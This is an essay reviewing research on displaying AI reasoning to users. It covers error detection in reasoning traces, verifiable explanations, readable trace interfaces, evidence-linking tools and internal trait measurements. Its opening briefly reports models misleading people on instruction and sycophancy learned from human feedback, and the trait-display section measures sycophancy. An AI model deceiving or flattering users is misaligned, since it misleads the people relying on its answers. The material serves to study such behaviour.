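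In all three studies, the models misled people because researchers had told them to. Training can unintentionally produce milder versions of this behaviour. Danry and colleagues note that human feedback may encourage a model to match users' beliefs instead of telling the truth, a tendency called sycophancy. Displayed reasoning could be affected similarly if a company tuned its summaries on users' ratings, which were a poor guide to a text's value in Palod and colleagues' experiment. OpenAI's policy of not training raw traces to please users does not by itself prevent this effect in the summaries that users read.

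### Judging the reasoning by the verdict

People sometimes judge an argument by its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* tested how this affects their ability to notice errors. Each of 800 online workers saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, and an AI's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers started with reasoning they had checked for errors, then in some versions removed an important step, introduced a contradiction or added an invented detail. Each situation had a version with the right verdict and one with the wrong verdict, according to the labels in an existing collection of moral scenarios.

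Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system to make similar judgments.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | When the verdict was right | When the verdict was wrong | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4% | 27% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 31% | 48% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% | 2.33 |
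| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% | 2.22 |

Participants noticed most contradictions and inventions but missed about 60% of the omissions. Trust was closely linked to agreement (r = 0.82), but contradictions and inventions still lowered trust by about a point, so the researchers go too far in concluding that people often equate trust with agreement regardless of flaws in the reasoning. The link is partly reasonable, because someone who thinks a moral verdict is wrong has a good reason not to rely on the same system for similar verdicts.

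The columns for right and wrong verdicts show that a wrong verdict made people 17 to 27 points more likely to report an error, even when the reasoning had none. It barely changed the gap in error reports between flawed and clean reasoning. For contradictions, that gap was 51 points with a right verdict and 55 with a wrong one. People who saw a wrong verdict were more suspicious of the reasoning in general, but not clearly better at telling flawed reasoning from clean.

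Their agreement depended far more on the verdict than on the argument. Right verdicts with contradictory reasoning averaged 4.62 out of 7 for agreement, while wrong verdicts with clean reasoning averaged 2.54. Good-looking reasoning therefore did not persuade people to accept moral conclusions they rejected. This resistance is probably weaker on questions where readers have no opinion, such as a hard physics problem. The study had no group that saw a verdict without reasoning, so it can't show whether reasoning raised acceptance.

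The researchers also varied the tone, using confident wording such as "definitely" and "it is evident that" in some versions and tentative wording such as "might" and "perhaps" in others. People reported errors 50.4% of the time with tentative wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording, but their trust and agreement hardly changed. Sun and colleagues, however, found that adding a sentence of confidence or doubt did change acceptance. An explicit statement of doubt is probably harder to overlook than a few altered words.

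The researchers may overstate the effect of tone when they describe it as a loss of error detection. They say the tone figures average the three kinds of flawed reasoning, but those kinds averaged about 58% in the main results, well above all three tone figures. The tone figures therefore seem to also include clean reasoning, so some of the drop could reflect fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement.

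The omissions matter most for current products, because a reasoning summary leaves out steps by design. A reader who sees only "Finding the third side, then adding up the sides" may assume that the missing arithmetic was sound. Some participants may likewise have assumed that a missing step was too obvious to mention. Omissions were also the most common error when the researchers examined reasoning from six AI models. AI checkers had trouble with them too. In repeated tests, one caught every contradiction but only 28.4% of omissions. Telling it to look specifically for missing steps raised detection to 90%, but it then also flagged half of the clean reasoning.

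### If the AI is usually right

A display that persuades people to accept an AI's advice can help those who are too reluctant to take it, like many in Berger and colleagues' datasets. A company could defend such a display by pointing out that its AI is usually right, but the display's value also depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

Suppose a display raises acceptance by Δ for all answers, and the AI is right with probability a. Let b be the benefit of accepting a right answer instead of rejecting it, and c the cost of accepting a wrong answer instead of rejecting it. For each answer shown, the display adds Δa acceptances of right answers and Δ(1 − a) acceptances of wrong ones. The expected gain is

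Δ[ab − (1 − a)c]

This is positive only if c is less than a/(1 − a) times b. That limit is 4 times b for an AI that is right 80% of the time, 19 times b at 95%, and 99 times b at 99%. The strength of the persuasion affects the size of the gain or loss, but not whether it is a gain or a loss.

Suppose an AI writes spreadsheet formulas that are right 95% of the time, and displaying its reasoning raises users' acceptance of both right and wrong formulas by ten percentage points. Accepting a right formula saves five minutes, while a wrong one takes 15 minutes to find and undo. The display's persuasive effect then saves users an average of 0.10 × (0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 15) = 0.4 minutes per question, or 40 minutes over 100 questions, even though it doesn't help them identify which formulas are wrong.

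Now suppose a small firm asks the AI whether it can end its lease early without a penalty. Accepting a right answer saves €200 in legal fees, while accepting a wrong one leads to a €10,000 penalty. The cost is 50 times the benefit, well above the limit of 19. The expected result is 0.10 × (0.95 × 200 − 0.05 × 10,000) = −€31 per question. The AI would have to be right more than 98% of the time for the same display to do more good than harm.

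The display can produce a gain on average and still cause some firms serious losses. Among 1,000 firms, it would lead 100 more to accept the answer. If the penalty were €3,000, 95 of these would save €200 each and five would lose €3,000 each, an average gain of €4 per question across all 1,000 firms.

The losses may also fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose the AI is right 97% of the time for nine users in ten, but only 77% of the time for the rest, perhaps because their circumstances are unusual. Its overall accuracy is still 95%. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, the display brings an average gain of 0.45Δb per answer, but the majority gain 0.67Δb while the minority lose 1.53Δb. In other cases, a wrong answer harms someone other than the person who accepts it. For example, a loan officer saves time by following a persuasive summary, but the applicant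 suffers if the summary is wrong.

Δ is fixed in the calculation, but people may be harder to persuade when more is at stake. In the copying-machine experiment, the empty reason made no difference to whether people granted big favours. If empty reasoning had equally little effect on decisions about leases, the expected loss would fall towards zero. However, this evidence comes from comparing two groups of 25 people at a photocopier, and Eiband and colleagues left high-risk decisions to future research.

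A company that wants people to accept more good answers could instead tell them how often the AI is right on similar questions. Someone who knows the figure is 95% can use the formula straight away and still take the lease to a lawyer. A display that makes both answers more convincing by the same amount gives them no reason to treat the two differently.

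## Displays that help people check an answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps people check whether the AI's answer is right.

### A maze route and a medical judgment

Their main example is an AI that reports whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. A user who sees only the answer must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws its route, the user can trace it to check whether it crosses a wall, which may be much faster than searching for a route.

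Easy checks can make even a poor AI useful. Suppose the AI is right with probability a, a person working alone is right with probability h, and the person can always tell when the AI is right. Together they are right with probability

a + (1 − a)h

In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a person sorts images into 1,000 categories with 80% accuracy, and the AI is only 10% accurate. Together they reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

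Most medical judgments can't be checked this way. Fok and Weld's review includes a study of sepsis treatment in which the AI showed how much each factor counted towards its recommendation. The display describes how the AI decided, but it doesn't establish whether the treatment will work. Even the outcome may not establish that, because nobody sees how the same patient would have done on a different treatment. Some parts of a medical answer may still be easy to check, such as a dose calculation or a statement that the patient's record lists an allergy.

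An explanation can also expose an obvious fault, as when an AI bases a diagnosis of lung cancer on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld argue that this seldom helps, because an AI can reach a wrong answer for reasons that look sensible. Users may also reject a correct answer because the AI's reasons for it are bad.

Fok and Weld's review covers 29 experimental results. In five, people who were given explanations did better than either people or the AI alone, and those were the only five in which Fok and Weld judged that the explanations let people verify the answer. In three others, people working with the AI did better than either alone, whether or not they were given explanations. The match is less impressive than it looks, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were published. For instance, they decided that written reasons let people verify answers to quiz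 questions but not to logic problems, although a careful reader can check a logical argument.

Checking an explanation can also confirm an answer without being able to refute it. A valid route proves that the maze has a way out, but a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is none. Fok and Weld expect that if the question is which of three exits is closest, drawing the route to one exit would barely help, while drawing the shortest route to each would. Like the single route, many traces support one answer and give the reader little to compare it with. Palod and colleagues tested arguments for and against an answer, which at least suggest where to look for a mistake.

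Fok and Weld consider verifiability more important than faithfulness for a single decision, because a sound proof is useful even if the AI did not use it to produce the answer. They accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what an AI can do.

### When people bother to check

A possible check is useless if nobody carries it out. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. In a simple version of this idea, checking is worthwhile if

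k < (1 − a) · q · L

where k is the cost of checking, 1 − a is the chance that the AI is wrong, q is the chance that the check reveals the error, and L is the loss from accepting a wrong answer.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes that had four possible exits and an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some of the 340 people in the first study saw only the AI's suggested exit, while others also saw its route drawn on the maze. On large mazes (50 × 50 squares), people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. On small and medium mazes, the route made no clear difference, perhaps because finding the exit without it took little more effort.

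The form of the explanation also mattered. People accepted more wrong suggestions when the researchers gave the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") than when they saw it drawn. With the list, they did no better than with the suggestion alone. The list contained the same information as the drawing but took more work to use. A long text trace is probably more like the list than the drawing.

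In a study of 114 people, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions from the AI when solving a maze correctly earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent, as the inequality predicts. If the AI is wrong one time in five and a check always reveals the error, checking is worth at most 10 cents at the higher reward and 0.2 cents at the lower one.

The most effective display turned the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion, though each saw only about three. But software can colour the route this way only if it has already located the error, and a product that can do that could withdraw the answer instead. The researchers also gave every wrong suggestion a route through a wall, a clear sign of error that wrong answers in ordinary use often lack.

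Under this inequality, if an AI system's accuracy rises from 80% to 99%, the expected benefit of checking an answer falls to a twentieth of what it was. Users then have good reason to check less, unless a mistake would have very serious consequences or the display makes checking almost effortless.

### Readable traces

Raw traces are hard to read, so using them to check an answer takes a lot of effort. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) had people rate four kinds of text that accompanied answers about the timing of events. The answers depended on facts in a short passage.

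| Text with the answer | "I could follow each step" (1 to 5) | Mental demand (1 to 5) | Frustration (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace from DeepSeek's R1 | 3.46 | 4.65 | 4.58 |
| Summary of that trace | 4.54 | 2.87 | 2.04 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 4.28 | 2.92 | 2.42 |
| Relevant facts picked from the passage | 4.84 | 2.31 | 2.42 |

As in the same team's *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, people rated raw traces least interpretable even though they were the best training material. In this study, they were best for three of the four models tested. People found it easiest to follow text that only identified the facts needed for the answer, but that text was among the worst for training. The ratings are opinions, and participants did not have to decide whether the answers were right.

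In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) tried to make the raw trace easier to read. One participant compared the raw trace to "a book without chapters". In their system, a second model sorts the lines of an R1 trace into four phases (defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking and refining it, and settling on an answer) and writes a short summary of each. The user sees the phases as blocks or along a timeline, and can click through to the original text.

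Eighteen people each reviewed three traces, one as plain text and one in each of the two displays. With either display, their descriptions of the model's strategy scored a median of 1.5 out of 2, compared with 1 for plain text. They rated the tasks easier with the timeline (6 out of 7, compared with 4) and reported a lower workload with the blocks. They also estimated how much of the trace consisted of checking much more accurately with the displays, but the displays showed that share directly.

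ReTrace did not improve people's judgments of the answers. Of the 18 participants, 17 judged correctly with plain text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The problems left almost no room for improvement. One asked how many hair clips someone sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. About 65% of the steps in R1's trace for this problem were checking and refining, but a reader can add 48 and 24 faster than they can explore any display of the trace. ReTrace might help more when the trace contains something that readers can't easily work out themselves.

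### Highlights, edits and requests

Highlighting makes an answer easier to check by directing the reader to a particular passage. It works well if that passage settles the question. In Fok and Weld's illustration, an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace. In a second illustration, the AI labels a film review positive and highlights the praise in its opening lines, which gives a false impression of the review because the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible.

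The same risk applies to traces. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026) reports that Nguyen and colleagues found that highlights in a chain of thought can help users recognise correct answers but can also make incorrect ones persuasive.

For long traces, Conklin and North propose choosing which steps to bring to the reader's attention first with the rule

S = U × D

where U is how uncertain a step is and D is how much of the conclusion depends on it. In the triangle problem, the third side of 13 cm would have a high D because the total depends on it, while a remark about units would not. They present the rule as an untested idea, and D is itself an estimate because software has to infer which steps depend on which.

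Other designs let users change the reasoning. Pang and colleagues' Hippo lets them review and modify it by topic. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) summarizes earlier research as finding that an editable structure gave users a greater sense of control than plain text and made them more aware of the assumptions in the reasoning. These effects are useful, but they don't establish that users caught more wrong answers.

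Editing changes the user's task from checking the reasoning to experimenting with it. A user could replace an assumption and see whether the answer changes. Conklin and North point out that changing the text on the screen doesn't affect the answer until the model runs again with the new text. They add that a deleted assumption may remain in an earlier answer, in a summary or in the encrypted record that some companies use to continue a conversation. They also note that because a model's output varies, one changed answer doesn't prove that the edit caused the change.

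Displays also differ in whether the explanation appears automatically or only when the user asks for it. Sîrbu, Schelhorn and Gnewuch (2025), in *Explanation Provision Strategies in LLM-based Data Assistants*, compared the two in an online experiment with 96 people doing data analysis. They found that explanations on request reduced unnecessary mental effort, and that lower effort was associated with more trust and better performance. This is weaker than a finding that providing explanations on request directly improved performance.

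The advantage of explanations on request looks fragile. A thesis, *The Role of Automatic Versus User-Invoked Explanations in Enhancing User Trust*, describes what appears to be the same experiment, also with 96 people, but reports no difference in cognitive effort between the two approaches. The two accounts may use different measures of effort. Sun and colleagues likewise found no significant difference in acceptance when they varied the timing of a rationale.

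Showing explanations on request saves time for people who already know the answer. But people ask for one only if they have doubts, and a fluent wrong answer may not raise any.

### Evidence for each claim

The interface in *PaperTrail* links each claim in an AI's answer to evidence in research papers, so readers can check the answer against something other than the model's own words. It marks claims that have no matching evidence. It also lists relevant points from the papers that the answer leaves out, which ordinary citations don't show.

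The 26 participants, all researchers at NASA centres, edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on plans for Mars exploration. They edited one with PaperTrail and the other with an ordinary interface that linked sentences to passages in the papers. Average trust in the model was 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the ordinary interface, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. Reliance did not differ significantly (0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it). Participants also found PaperTrail less usable, and several complained of slow responses and a cluttered screen.

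The researchers interpret this as a gap between trust and behaviour, and the comments partly support that interpretation. One participant wrote that the time limit made them depend on the AI more and check less. But the study measured reliance by how much of the draft people left unchanged, so someone who checked a sentence, found it correct and kept it would count as relying on the AI just as much as someone who never looked. The result therefore doesn't show how much people checked, or whether they kept more false statements than they should have.

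PaperTrail's analysis can also be wrong. In a test on biomedical abstracts, the system extracted 88% of the claims that human annotators had marked. On a second dataset, it extracted 62% of the reference claims, which another model had written. If the system misses a claim in a paper, it may mark a well-supported sentence as unsupported, and readers can discover the error only by opening the paper.

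### Measurements in place of words

Karny and colleagues' display replaces the model's account of itself with live measurements of six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, in the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. It extends Neural Transparency, an earlier tool with a fixed chart.

To measure a trait, the researchers first had the model answer the same questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to show its opposite. They averaged the model's internal activations for each set of answers and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a vector v, a direction in the model's internal space that corresponds to the trait. When a user sends a message, the system takes the activations a at the message's last token, before the model starts its reply, and calculates

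s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

In two dimensions, v = (3, 4) and a = (5, 0) would give a score of 15/25 = 0.6. The actual vectors have thousands of dimensions. The researchers rescale the scores so that users can compare traits. A circular chart shows the current scores, a second panel tracks one trait through the conversation, and a label marks the largest change after each message.

In the study, 246 people read a chatbot's instructions, predicted its traits, talked to it for ten minutes and then rated the traits again. Everyone did this first without a chart. With a second chatbot, some again had no chart, some had a fixed chart based only on the instructions, and some had the live version. The researchers measured calibration error as the typical distance between a person's final ratings and the model's average scores. Having either chart modestly reduced the error (d = −0.36), and the live version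 had a similarly modest advantage over the fixed one (d = −0.32). Only people without a chart became more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour.

The study used the same scores to draw the live chart and to mark participants' ratings. A participant could therefore do well by remembering the chart, whether or not it described the chatbot's behaviour accurately. Karny and colleagues reply that participants had to judge the whole conversation, not read off a single value. That makes the task harder, but the ratings were still marked against the chart's own scores.

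For example, one participant asked for advice about making friends, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The internal score averaged −0.38, so the researchers counted this as a large error. The model may have been in an unempathetic state while writing kind words, or the score may not have captured something the participant could see. Independent ratings of the replies would help decide between these explanations.

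The scores closely tracked the level of each trait that the researchers requested in test instructions, but they responded less to some conversations. With the ordinary assistant, simulated messages designed to draw out empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66 on average, but messages designed to draw out sycophancy, arguably the trait that matters most to someone seeking honest advice, raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06.

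Users could not tell from even perfect trait scores whether an answer is correct, since a model that isn't flattering anyone can still add the sides of a triangle incorrectly. Conklin and North add that an active internal feature doesn't necessarily contribute to the output. They recommend testing whether people make better decisions with such measurements than with the conversation alone. Users of closed models would also depend on the company to supply the measurements.

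### Redesigning one answer panel

Suppose a small firm uploads its lease to an AI product and asks whether it can leave early without a penalty. The product first displays "Reviewing the lease and looking for break clauses. I want to give a clear, practical answer." It then answers that the firm can leave on 30 June 2027 without a penalty if it gives notice by 1 April. The displayed thinking contains nothing the firm could check.

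A redesigned panel could replace it with the following items.

| What the panel shows | What the firm can do | What the panel can honestly claim |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 12, copied word for word with a link to its page: the tenant may leave on 30 June 2027 with 90 days' written notice if all rent is paid | Read the clause in context | These words appear in the uploaded lease, because software compared the text |
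| 30 June 2027 − 90 days = 1 April 2027 | Repeat the calculation | A calendar program produced this date |
| Every passage containing "terminate", "penalty" or "repay" | Look for other costs of leaving | The search found these passages, but other wording may matter |
| "Is all your rent paid?" | Check its own records | The answer depends on a fact the AI does not have |
| A reasoning summary, closed until the user clicks | Look for further points to check | A second model wrote this summary, which may omit things that affected the answer |

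Clause 12 shows that the firm has a right to leave, just as a valid route shows that the maze can be solved. The words "without a penalty" are harder to support because any clause in the lease could impose one. Clause 27, for example, might require a tenant who leaves early to repay a rent-free period. The search would find that clause if it uses the word "repay" but miss it if it uses "reimburse". The answer should therefore change to something like "Clause 12 lets you leave on 30 June 2027, but clause 27 may add a cost."

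The panel should not be labeled "How the AI reached this answer", because nothing in it establishes that. It also should not describe the whole answer as "verified" when software has checked only the quotation and the date. Conklin and North similarly want interfaces to label a model's stated reasons, outside evidence and internal measurements separately, and to indicate when one of them is unavailable.

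To test the panel, a team could randomly assign people who run small firms to see either the new version or the answer alone. Both groups should have the lease open, since real users would. Lawyers would establish the right answers in advance. The wrong answers shown to participants should be mistakes the model actually made, including some where the quoted clause is accurate but another clause changes the result. Making half of the answers wrong would give the team enough errors to study, though it might make people more suspicious than in normal use.

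The main measures would be the shares of right and wrong answers that people accept and how long they take. Ratings of trust and helpfulness would be secondary. A third group could see a panel of the same length with irrelevant clauses, to test whether any benefit comes from the content.

The groups would have to be much larger than in most experiments on displayed reasoning. Suppose people accept 54% of wrong answers without the panel, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 44% with it. If all the judgments were independent, each group would need about 390 judgments of wrong answers. If each person judges four wrong answers and a person's judgments have a correlation of 0.1, each group needs 30% more judgments, which means about 127 people. Differences between leases would raise that number further.

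The team should also decide beforehand what would count as success. With Δ(right) and Δ(wrong) again standing for the changes in acceptance, and the earlier figures of €200 saved by accepting a right answer and €10,000 lost by accepting a wrong one, the average gain per question is

a · Δ(right) · €200 − (1 − a) · Δ(wrong) · €10,000

Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time, and the panel makes people accept right answers five percentage points less often and wrong answers 20 points less often. Per question, the firm loses €9.50 from extra caution and saves €100 in penalties, a net gain of €90.50. The panel would then be worth using if the extra checking costs less than that.
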